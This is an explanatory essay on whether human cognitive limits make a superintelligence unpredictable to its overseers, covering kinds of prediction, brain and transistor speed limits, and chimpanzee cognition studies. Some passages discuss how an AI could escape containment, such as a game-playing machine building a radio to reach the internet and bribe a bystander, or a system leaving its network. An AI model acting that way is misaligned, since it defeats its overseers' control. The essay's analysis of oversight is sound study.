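# Whether human cognitive limits make a superintelligence's behaviour unpredictable to its overseers

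## What is being claimed, and what would count as predicting a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety believe such a system would be unpredictable to its overseers, the people or groups who judge whether an AI system may act and have to stop it if it should not. One common argument is that human brains are small and slow compared with what engineers could build, so a superintelligence would surpass people roughly as people surpass chimpanzees, and chimpanzees do not foresee what people will do.

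Definitions of superintelligence vary in wording more than in substance. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines it as "intelligence of far greater than human levels". In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Vinge (1993) quotes him at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Neither definition includes unpredictability, so the claim that a superintelligence would be unpredictable needs a separate argument.

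### Three kinds of prediction

Someone who learned the rules of chess last week, playing against a strong chess program, can predict some things about the program but not others. Exact-action prediction means saying in advance which particular step a system will take. The novice will mostly be wrong about which piece the program will move next, and to which square. Outcome prediction means saying in advance what result a system will bring about, without saying how. The novice can be nearly certain before the game starts that the program will win. Limit prediction means saying in advance that a system will not cross a stated line, whatever else it does. The novice can also be confident that the program will not knock over the board.

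The novice needs different knowledge for each prediction. Predicting the move takes chess skill. Predicting the winner takes some idea of what the program is playing for and how it has done against better players. To predict that the program won't knock over the board, the novice only has to know that it has no arm. Chess skill doesn't help with that last prediction, but knowledge of the machine's hardware might.

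Someone can therefore be good at one kind of prediction and very bad at another, and confidence about the outcome gives no assurance about the limits. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) observes that the developers of the chess machine Deep Blue could not predict its specific moves, only that it would try to win by any actions available to it. Those actions were limited to legal chess moves, whereas a system with internet access has a much wider range of actions available.

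Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with noughts and crosses. If a machine can only make moves in the game, then even with perfect play it can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, since people can play that game perfectly too. The entry describes a machine that instead turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The scenario is fanciful, but it shows that the limit prediction depends on a belief about what the machine can reach, which perfect knowledge of the game does not support.

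Outcome predictions also have a weakness, because they cover only the result that somebody thought to name. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills up with unsold bottles and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If he had predicted only that the factory would make a great many bottles, he would have been right but would not have foreseen the bankruptcy.

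Predicting a superintelligence's exact actions is seldom an end in itself for overseers. Airline passengers don't know what the pilot will do with the controls, but they board because they have good grounds for expecting to arrive safely. An overseer with equally good grounds for trusting a superintelligence could tolerate many surprises in its individual steps, but those grounds are hard to get.

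Predictions also differ in how reliable they have to be, so whether a system counts as unpredictable depends partly on the definition. Yampolskiy calls a system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions it will take, even when they know its terminal goals (the things it pursues for their own sake). Someone who correctly predicted nine actions in ten would fail that test. He grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, so a system could be unpredictable in his sense and still regular enough for an insurer to cover.

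### Unpredictable, unexplainable, incomprehensible

Yampolskiy distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility. A system is unpredictable when people cannot say beforehand what it will do. A decision is unexplainable when nobody can give an account of it that is both accurate and simple enough to use, and incomprehensible when people cannot follow a full and accurate account of it.

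Predicting what something will do is different from understanding how it works or explaining it afterwards. A chess coach can often explain, after the game, a move that nobody in the room expected. People who take aspirin for a headache predict relief without knowing how the drug works. Everyone understands how a lottery machine tumbles its balls, but nobody can name next week's numbers. So evidence that people cannot follow a system's workings does not settle whether they can predict its results, and even a perfect explanation of one decision may be little help in predicting the next.

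An agent is "cognitively uncontainable" in some domain if its possible strategies there cannot all fit in the observer's mind. Arbital also describes a strong form, in which the agent uses facts the observer does not know, so the observer would not recognise a winning strategy even on seeing it. In its example, an eleventh-century person who wants a cooler house would understand running river water over nearby surfaces but not a sketch of an air conditioner.

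It is a good example of a strategy that nobody could have foreseen, but a weaker example of a limit on human thought, because people in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people now. They lacked physics, and a patient teacher could have taught them some. The case shows that missing knowledge can make a strategy unrecognisable, but leaves open whether there are strategies that humans could not understand however much they were taught.

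People arguing about superintelligence easily confuse behaviour that is hard to predict today with behaviour that is unpredictable in principle. Better instruments, more study or a longer record can overcome the first problem but not the second.

Wiener worried about something in between. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build, but understanding might take years, or generations, while the machine finishes its task in an afternoon. He compared the operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they sense their body's position too late. Such operators have a working switch but do not know when to use it. It makes little practical difference to them whether the machine was unpredictable in principle or merely acted faster than they could understand it.

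A system that surprises people is also not always cleverer than they are. Arbital notes that an AI system could baffle people by searching among options that humans handle badly, while being less competent than a human overall. An observer therefore cannot tell from surprise alone whether a machine's odd move is brilliant or poor.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument from human cognitive limits runs as follows.

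1. Biology caps human thought.
2. Machines lack that cap.
3. The resulting gap is one of kind, as between chimpanzee and human.
4. A lesser mind cannot predict a greater one.
5. So overseers cannot predict a superintelligence, or judge whether it is predictable.

The claims that biology caps human thought and that machines escape the cap are about capacity, not prediction. The online book chapter *Plenty of Room Above Us* states both in a typical way: the human level is an accident of evolution, owed to slow neurons and to the size of skull that fits through a birth canal, and designers of machines need not respect either constraint. Someone could accept all of this and still expect to predict machines rather well. People don't find pocket calculators mysterious, for example, even though calculators are far better than they are at arithmetic.

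The comparison with chimpanzees adds the claim that a superintelligence would differ from humans in kind. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in more than speed. He illustrates the distinction by imagining a dog's mind run at high speed and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He admits that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. Philosophers call the human side of such a gap "cognitive closure", the inability of a kind of mind to form the concepts needed to grasp some truth.

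If the gap is one of kind, exact-action prediction suffers first, because nobody can name in advance an act they cannot conceive of. Limit prediction may also suffer, because an overseer who forbids acts one by one can forbid only those that somebody has thought of. Forbidding a result, such as anyone's death, avoids the need for a list, but the overseer then needs grounds for believing that the system will not hit on any way to cause it. The damage to outcome prediction is less obvious, since a dog can know that a walk is coming without understanding car keys.

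The claim that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one is plausible mainly for exact actions. The careful version, Vinge's principle, is that a less capable agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one in a rich domain. A domain is rich if it is too complicated for the predictor to already know the best move. Chess is rich in this sense, unlike noughts and crosses. The usual argument for the principle is that a person who could predict every move of a better player could make those moves and play as well. Yampolskiy presents a version of this argument as a proof.

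Overseers, however, care most about where a superintelligence will end up and what it will never do. To reach the conclusion, a defender of the argument has to show that being unable to predict its exact actions also leaves them unable to predict these outcomes and limits. This plainly does not follow in the chess game, but the novice there knows the program's aim, has a long record of its past games, and knows that it can act only on the board. Overseers of a superintelligence might have none of these advantages, and the argument is strongest where they are missing.

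The last clause makes a separate claim, about judging whether the system is predictable in any of the three senses rather than making the predictions. People who cannot forecast the weather can still check how often the forecasters were right. Yampolskiy himself quotes the observation that an agent designing another agent has to approve the design without knowing the new agent's exact future actions. Deep Blue's programmers managed to do this, but for a machine that could only play chess.

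### Where the argument comes from

In 1960 Wiener rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what its makers have put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, became markedly better than the man who had programmed it. He argued from this and from the speed of machines that operators might understand what a machine was doing too late to intervene. His argument did not rely on any difference in kind between minds, and he thought the brain was, for the time being, superior in the higher areas of logic.

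Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into this problem in his own fiction. He never wrote the sequel he had planned to an early story, which would have followed the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist has to specify exactly what a character says and does, so Vinge's difficulty was almost purely one of predicting exact actions.

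In the 1993 essay, Vinge extended it to the future as a whole. He reported that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" and that their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

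Yampolskiy quotes two early dissenters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and to arrange matter according to values that its creators could influence. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to deny that useful predictions were possible and proposed starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Their predictions concerned outcomes and limits, and neither claimed to know a superintelligence's next move. A few years after his essay, Vinge himself put the point more modestly in *Singularity* (1998), writing that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which is a much weaker claim than that they would be unknowable.

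Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety writer, gave the distinction between actions and outcomes its best-known form in 2008, when he described a "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable results. This was later named Vingean uncertainty, which means being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the result. Yampolskiy followed in 2019 with his proof and concluded that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI permanently impossible, although he added that people can make some predictions about the systems they design. The title of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, repeats the claim. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a very confident prediction of an outcome. Some of the people who are most certain that nobody could foresee a superintelligence's actions are also the most certain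 of the outcome.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared Yampolskiy's with those of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers catastrophic risks manageable. The two men agree about the current state of AI, and both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

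In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his argument, Yampolskiy equates guaranteed safety with keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. This demands certainty from a limit prediction, a standard few machines of any kind would meet. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that are at least as smart as any system trying to manipulate them and that work rather like a spam filter. People would then not have to predict anything unaided, but they would need good reason to trust their assistants.

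## What do skull size and neural speed limit?

The argument from human cognitive limits starts with biology, which is mostly sound. Brains are small, slow and hard to enlarge, and engineers can build machines that are larger, faster and easier to expand. How each limit affects prediction is less clear, because someone who thinks slowly may still eventually reach the right answer.

Many of the usual figures come from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The excerpt in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* lists ten advantages he expects digital minds to have, five in hardware and five in software.

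### Size, energy and wiring

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, or nerve cells. Some anthropologists have suggested that the narrow birth canal of upright-walking mothers keeps the brain from growing much larger. The brain also needs a lot of energy. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, it makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest, and in newborns the share is 65%. A company can build a bigger computer by renting a warehouse and buying more electricity.

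Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. A sperm whale's brain is about five times as big as a human's, and a cow's is more than 100 times as big as a mouse's, but cows are no cleverer than mice. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth thinks the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the speed at which they signal are a better guide. Primates do well on this measure because their neurons stay small as their brains grow. If a rodent's brain grew in the usual way for rodents until it had as many neurons as a person's, it would weigh 45 kilograms.

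Even if the birth canal were no obstacle, a brain with more neurons would need longer connections. Signals would then take longer to travel unless the axons, the fibres that carry them, were thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes the signal only about 40% faster.

Making neurons smaller also fails, because their signals become unreliable. Neurons fire by opening ion channels, protein valves so small that heat alone can open them. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres thick has too few channels to average out these random openings, so a single channel opening by chance can set off a false signal. Axons in the human cortex are already close to that size.

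Researchers disagree about how much distance slows a large brain. Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, says axons thicken as brains grow, but not enough to offset the longer distances signals travel. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites work suggesting that a small number of very thick, fast fibres may compensate. Brain rhythms have kept much the same timing across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume, which would be odd if large brains were badly delayed.

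Laughlin doubts that there is a hard ceiling. He expects diminishing returns, with a much larger brain of the same design needing far more resources for little gain. This is a kind of limit, but it doesn't establish how much a person can understand with the brain they have.

### Bostrom's latency example

Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second and the speed of a modern processor at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Signals in axons travel at most 120 metres a second, while processors can communicate by light.

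He then asks how large a system can be if a signal has to get from any part to any other part and back within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres a second, the signal covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds it has each way. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, roughly 80 times that of a human brain, so by this test neural speed would allow a much larger brain than ours.

But 120 metres a second is the top speed, and thinner fibres are slower. At 10 metres a second, which is probably nearer the speed of many fibres in the cortex, the same calculation gives a maximum brain width of only 5 centimetres. Human brains are wider than that, so signals on their slower fibres must take longer than 10 milliseconds to cross the brain and return. Brains limit the delay partly by keeping most connections short and grouping neurons that do similar work.

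Bostrom gives a volume of 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres for electronics, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across, and a signal that crosses it in 5 milliseconds travels at about 210,000 kilometres a second. That is 70% of the speed of light in a vacuum and close to the speed of light in glass fibre. At the full speed of light, the sphere could be 1,500 kilometres across, with nearly three times the volume. His conclusion that the electronic system could be eighteen orders of magnitude larger is right at either speed.

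The comparison favours the machine, though, because it allows both systems the same 10 milliseconds. In that time, a neuron spikes twice at its peak rate, while a 2 gigahertz processor completes 20 million cycles. If a signal had to travel between any two parts of the machine and back within two cycles, the machine could be only about 10 centimetres across, which is smaller than a brain. Engineers could therefore build a computer the size of a dwarf planet, or one whose parts exchange signals as quickly, relative to its processing speed, as the parts of a brain do, but not both. The giant version would be less like one fast mind than many fast minds communicating with long delays.

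### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how many bits of information people process per second when they act deliberately. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Readers of English can usually guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit, and the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

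Finger speed might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before turning it. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or just under 12 bits a second. The record for memorising binary digits is about 5 bits a second, and the record for a shuffled pack of cards is about 18. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second and object recognition 30 to 50, so the headline figure of 10 is only a rough order of magnitude. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

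*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) found that people can select information for conscious attention at no more than 3 to 4 bits a second. People also seem to pursue only one line of deliberate thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told *Scientific American* that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit, and that nobody really knows why.

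*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection to the figure by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, but he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Overseers judge an AI system mostly by conscious thought, so his objection does not help them much.

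Jiang is more concerned with what the number measures. It counts only differences that change the result of a task, so hitting a key harder adds nothing. It also doesn't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head. A chess player who thinks for an hour and then chooses among 30 legal moves has produced about 5 bits, far fewer than a typist produces in an hour, but that doesn't mean the player thought less. The answers overseers need are often short too. Whether a system will leave its network is a yes-or-no question, and nearly all the work goes into finding out which answer is true.

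Working memory is also limited. Bostrom says people can hold no more than four or five chunks of information in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller's older and more famous figure was seven, plus or minus two. But chunks vary in size. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks, or one if a person recognises them as a year. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites Chase and Simon's finding that chunk size differs with expertise.

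Experts also rely on memories they never consciously review. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, retells the case of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about. He gave the order because the scene did not match the kitchen fires he remembered, but he could not explain it and at first put it down to extrasensory perception.

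Learning to predict a system takes practice with feedback. Sotala reproduces a list of professions in which experienced people perform well, including weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters, and a list of those in which they perform badly, including stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists. Weather forecasters have the same kind of neurons and the same working memory limits as stockbrokers, but they repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right. How well overseers learn to predict a system may depend as much on whether they get that kind of practice as on the limits of their brains.

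### Why switching speed is not thinking speed

*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) says that standard computers process information up to eight orders of magnitude faster than the human brain. This doesn't show that a machine mind would think that much faster, because a transistor switching and a neuron firing are different amounts of work, and nobody knows how many transistor switches a thought would require.

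Yudkowsky and Soares make some allowance for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*. They suppose that a transistor switches a billion times a second and that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand switches in a row. The transistor could then do the work of a million spikes a second. They put the fastest neurons at a hundred spikes a second, which makes the machine 10,000 times faster. Bostrom's figures of 2 billion cycles and 200 spikes a second give the same factor if each spike again takes a thousand cycles. At that rate, an hour of machine thought equals 10,000 hours of human thought, or about 417 days.

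They present this as a point about what physics allows, and acknowledge that the thousand switches cover the information a spike carries but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no agreement on how much computation that takes, but would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further switches in a row.

The estimate also assumes that the machine has circuits for all its neurons and runs them at the same time. A single 2 gigahertz processor would need 50 seconds to process 100 billion neurons in turn, even if it spent only one cycle on each. A real neuron can fire 10,000 times in 50 seconds, so this machine would be thousands of times slower than a brain.

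Adding processors helps only with work that can be split up. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explains this with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, then *n* processors make it faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a program's work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it slightly less than ten times faster, because the other 10% still has to run in order. Extra processors may help more by letting a machine take on a larger problem in the same time. Sotala also collects estimates of the computing power a digital mind would need, from 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second for an efficient design to 10<sup>25</sup> for a detailed copy of a human brain. That is a very wide range from which to derive a speed.

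The language models of 2026 show how much faster a chip can switch than a model can think. The recommended pace for narrating a talk in English is 160 words a minute, so a mind 10,000 times faster would narrate at about 27,000 words a second. A model that writes 100 words a second, roughly the pace of a quick chatbot, is only about 40 times as fast as the narrator, far short of 10,000 times, let alone ten million, even though its chips switch billions of times a second. To produce each fragment of a word, the model has to pass signals through its whole network, layer by layer, before it can start on the next. Better hardware will raise the speed, and writing is an imperfect measure of thought in models as in people.

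### What the limits do to prediction

An unaided person couldn't keep up in real time with a machine that thought even 40 times faster. At 10,000 times faster, the machine would do more than 27 years of human thinking in a day, and it would be far ahead by the time an overseer had guessed its next step. Wiener's worry that operators will understand too late applies even if a person could follow each of the machine's thoughts.

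It does not show that any of those thoughts is beyond a person who has more time. Bostrom points out that the brain cannot do much more than a hundred operations in a row in under a second, but at that rate it can do nearly three million in an eight-hour day. Writing similarly helps people work around limited memory. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but a patient schoolchild can do it on paper. Bostrom suggests that minds with larger working memories might grasp at once relationships that people can handle only "via plodding calculation", which would mean that people can still work them out.

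Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes of information. No single overseer could learn everything relevant to a superintelligence's plans, but a group can divide the subjects among its members. Brain implants look less promising. Elon Musk founded Neuralink to widen the connection between brains and computers, but Zheng and Meister predict that he would still communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone already allows.

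A defender of the argument can reply that some plans may make sense only to a mind that sees all the parts together, so a thousand specialists who each understand one part might miss the overall plan. Groups are also slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, observes that ten people looking for a fact on the internet find it only a bit faster than one person would, and that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. These problems make it doubtful that adding people would always be enough, but they are not evidence that there are thoughts no person could follow. Skull volume and firing rates can't provide that evidence either.

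All these aids take time, so it matters a great deal whether a system has to wait for approval before it acts. If it does, its overseers can spend a month reviewing a plan that it produced in a minute, although they may have a lot to read. They won't have that time if the system acts as fast as it thinks. Some of its actions will be slow in any case, such as building a factory, because concrete takes time to set.

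A system's speed mainly hinders prediction of its exact actions, because a prediction of the next step is useless once the system has taken that step. Overseers can work on predicting the outcomes and the system's limits before it runs. For example, engineers can spend a year checking a building for any route from a computer to the internet before they switch the computer on, however fast it is.

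Some obstacles to prediction don't come from human biology. Sotala notes that small errors in a weather forecast grow with time, so forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty, so if its plans depended on next month's weather, it might not know their outcome either.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively, so it can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. The physical limits of brains support the possibility of some of these kinds more than others.

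| Constraint on brains | What a machine gains without it | Kind it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Skull, birth canal and energy budget | More processors, or more copies of the same mind | Collective |
| Peak firing rate | More steps in a row each second | Speed |
| Axon speed | A larger system with the same delay, or shorter delays at the same size | Collective or speed |
| About 10 bits a second of deliberate behaviour | Faster reading, choosing and acting | Speed |
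| One line of deliberate thought at a time | Many lines at once | Collective |
| Four or five chunks of working memory | More of a problem in view at once | Quality, perhaps |

Only the last row bears directly on the quality of thought, and it is uncertain because people can enlarge their chunks and write things down. Comparing human and ape brains may suggest that more neurons produce better thoughts as well as more of them, but counting processors cannot establish that.

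Bostrom's better argument for quality is about software. People recognise faces easily because the brain has specialised machinery for vision, but they have to use general-purpose reasoning for engineering or programming. A machine might have something like a visual system for program code, which would let it see immediately what programmers have to work out.

People also have specialised machinery for understanding other minds, and it may mislead them. Sotala cites experiments in which people kept treating non-human minds as human even after the experimenters had told them not to. He argues that people will therefore start from false premises when they try to predict a digital mind by intuition. They can learn better premises with experience, but a mind that keeps changing itself might change faster than they learn. This threatens prediction more directly than the limit on skull size does,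 since it would apply even to a machine no faster or larger than a brain.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks that each of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others, so a machine that was only fast could use its extra years to design one that was better. Overseers who could follow the first machine's reasoning, given enough time, might not be able to follow the second's. Whether any amount of time would be enough depends on whether minds can differ in kind as well as in speed and number, and the figures for neurons and transistors do not settle that.

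## Does the gap between chimpanzees and humans show what we would be to a superintelligence?

Many writers treat the chimpanzee as proof that minds can differ in kind. Chimpanzees are one of humans' two closest living relatives, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a great ape's. Yet people have built cities and worked out why stars shine, while a chimpanzee that spends thirty years next to a zoo's ticket office will never learn what a ticket is. These writers argue that if a brain three times as large makes that much difference, a machine with a much bigger advantage over people would do things people could never understand, let alone predict.

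Yudkowsky adds that the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side on a scale of intelligence that includes other animals, though people tend to imagine them at opposite ends. *Plenty of Room Above Us* makes the same comparison with a mouse, which is much further below the village idiot than he is below Einstein. Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, gives this view numbers in order to criticise it. On this view, a rat scores 30, a chimpanzee 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100, while a future AI system might score many hundreds of points more. If this view were right, the chimpanzee comparison would understate how far a superintelligence would exceed people.

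The argument assumes that individual brainpower created the gap between chimpanzees and people, that this gap leaves chimpanzees unable to predict people, and that a similar gap could separate us from a superintelligence. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have evidence about the first two assumptions. The third is a more philosophical question.

### Apes and toddlers

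Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. Ten tasks were about physical things, such as keeping track of a reward that somebody moved or choosing a tool that would work. Six were about other people, such as copying a solution or working out what somebody was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both groups of tasks.

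| Trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what somebody was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, and much worse with the stick. They did far better on the social tasks, especially in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that human children have an early, specialised ability to learn from other people, and that most other human skills depend on it. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

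They also mention another explanation, that humans may be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children beat the apes at physical tasks in which they had to work out a cause before touching anything, such as telling which cup a rattle came from. This explanation is more encouraging for overseers, because predicting an AI system largely means reasoning about causes that nobody can see.

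The tests are not a good measure of overall intelligence, though. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens. Either ravens are about as clever as chimpanzees or the tests miss something that separates them. The humans in the original experiment were also toddlers, and adults would beat chimpanzees at nearly everything on the list. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the adult advantage comes from than of how large it is.

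After reviewing research on many species, Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue similarly in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that human intelligence has no essential ingredient that animals entirely lack, apart from complex language. They attribute science and technology to "communities of knowledge", in which each person relies on what many others have found out. Language is a large exception, but it makes the gap between humans and chimpanzees less a difference between individual brains, since a lone human without teachers or books would look much less impressive beside a chimpanzee.

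### Chimpanzees and number memory

Vinding says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. The best-known evidence comes from a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* compared him with nine university students. Five numerals flashed on a touch screen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. A player who guessed would succeed once in 120 tries.

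When the numerals were visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students did about equally well. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for people to look around the screen, he got about 79% of the trials right, far more than any of the students. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

But Ayumu had practised far more than the people he was compared with. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched his accuracy after practising the task. In another experiment, two students who had practised did substantially better than he had.

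Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a version of the test online, and about 170 people played it. With five numerals, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's score, although the online numerals always ran from 1 without gaps, which made the task easier. With nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts. Roberts and Quillinan still think chimpanzees are better, because chimpanzees can reportedly manage eight numerals about 80% of the time.

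Chimpanzees and humans perform similarly on other memory tests. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a task in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best performers remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. People can hold about four or five chunks in mind. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, responded in about 0.7 seconds when putting numbers in order, while untrained adults took between 1 and 1.5 seconds.

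A bigger working memory is probably not what allowed people to build cities. This weakens the argument that a machine with a vast memory must be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. It also means a very large gap can come from something a memory test would not reveal, so an overseer could not rule one out by measuring a system's memory and speed.

### King Kong in the haystack

Chimpanzees can predict some of what people do. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed films to 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eye movements. In one film, a man watches somebody in a King Kong costume hide in one of two haystacks. The man leaves, and King Kong runs away while he is gone. The man then returns with a stick to hit the haystack. An ape that expects the man to act on his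 mistaken belief should look at the haystack where he last saw King Kong, even though the ape knows it is empty.

The man walked up between the haystacks with his eyes on a marker halfway between them. Twelve human adults who saw only this part of the films could not tell which haystack he would hit, so his movements gave the apes no useful clue. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where he last saw King Kong. In a second film, the man searched for a stone that King Kong had stolen. Seventeen apes looked first at the box where he would expect to find it, and 5 looked first at the other.

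Duke Today's *Apes Understand That Some Things Are All in Your Head* (2016) quotes Krupenye saying that no nonhuman animal had passed a version of the false-belief test before. Human infants under two give similar results.

The evidence is weaker than the news reports suggest. The haystack result was not statistically significant by itself. When Krupenye and colleagues repeated that film with the same apes, the count was 19 to 12, which could easily be chance, although the two haystack runs together were significant.

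Science News' *Chimps, other apes take mind reading to humanlike level* reports that 23 of the 29 apes that saw both films anticipated the man's mistake at least once. But an ape that picked a side at random in each film would have a 75% chance of being right at least once, so the 17-to-5 result is better evidence.

The same team later replaced the people with moving shapes, and the apes showed no significant preference, with 14 of 22 looking first at the expected box. This is some evidence that the apes had been following a person's beliefs in the earlier films, although 14 is not far from the earlier 17. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) found further evidence with a different method that let the apes help a person.

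If these results hold up, a lesser mind can sometimes predict the exact action of a greater one. But the films made this easy, because the man had two places to search, wanted something an ape could understand, and used a stick. If he had left to phone a vet who had a dart gun, no ape would have known what the call was for.

Chimpanzees can also make outcome predictions about people from experience. A chimpanzee in a zoo can learn when its keepers bring food, but it will not foresee their decision to move it to another zoo. In 1912, the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the similar example of a chicken that expects food from the man who has fed it every day of its life, until he wrings its neck. An overseer who relied only on a system's past behaviour might make the same mistake. Unlike the chicken, though, an overseer can also ask what purpose that behaviour serves.

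### Language as a step from zero to one

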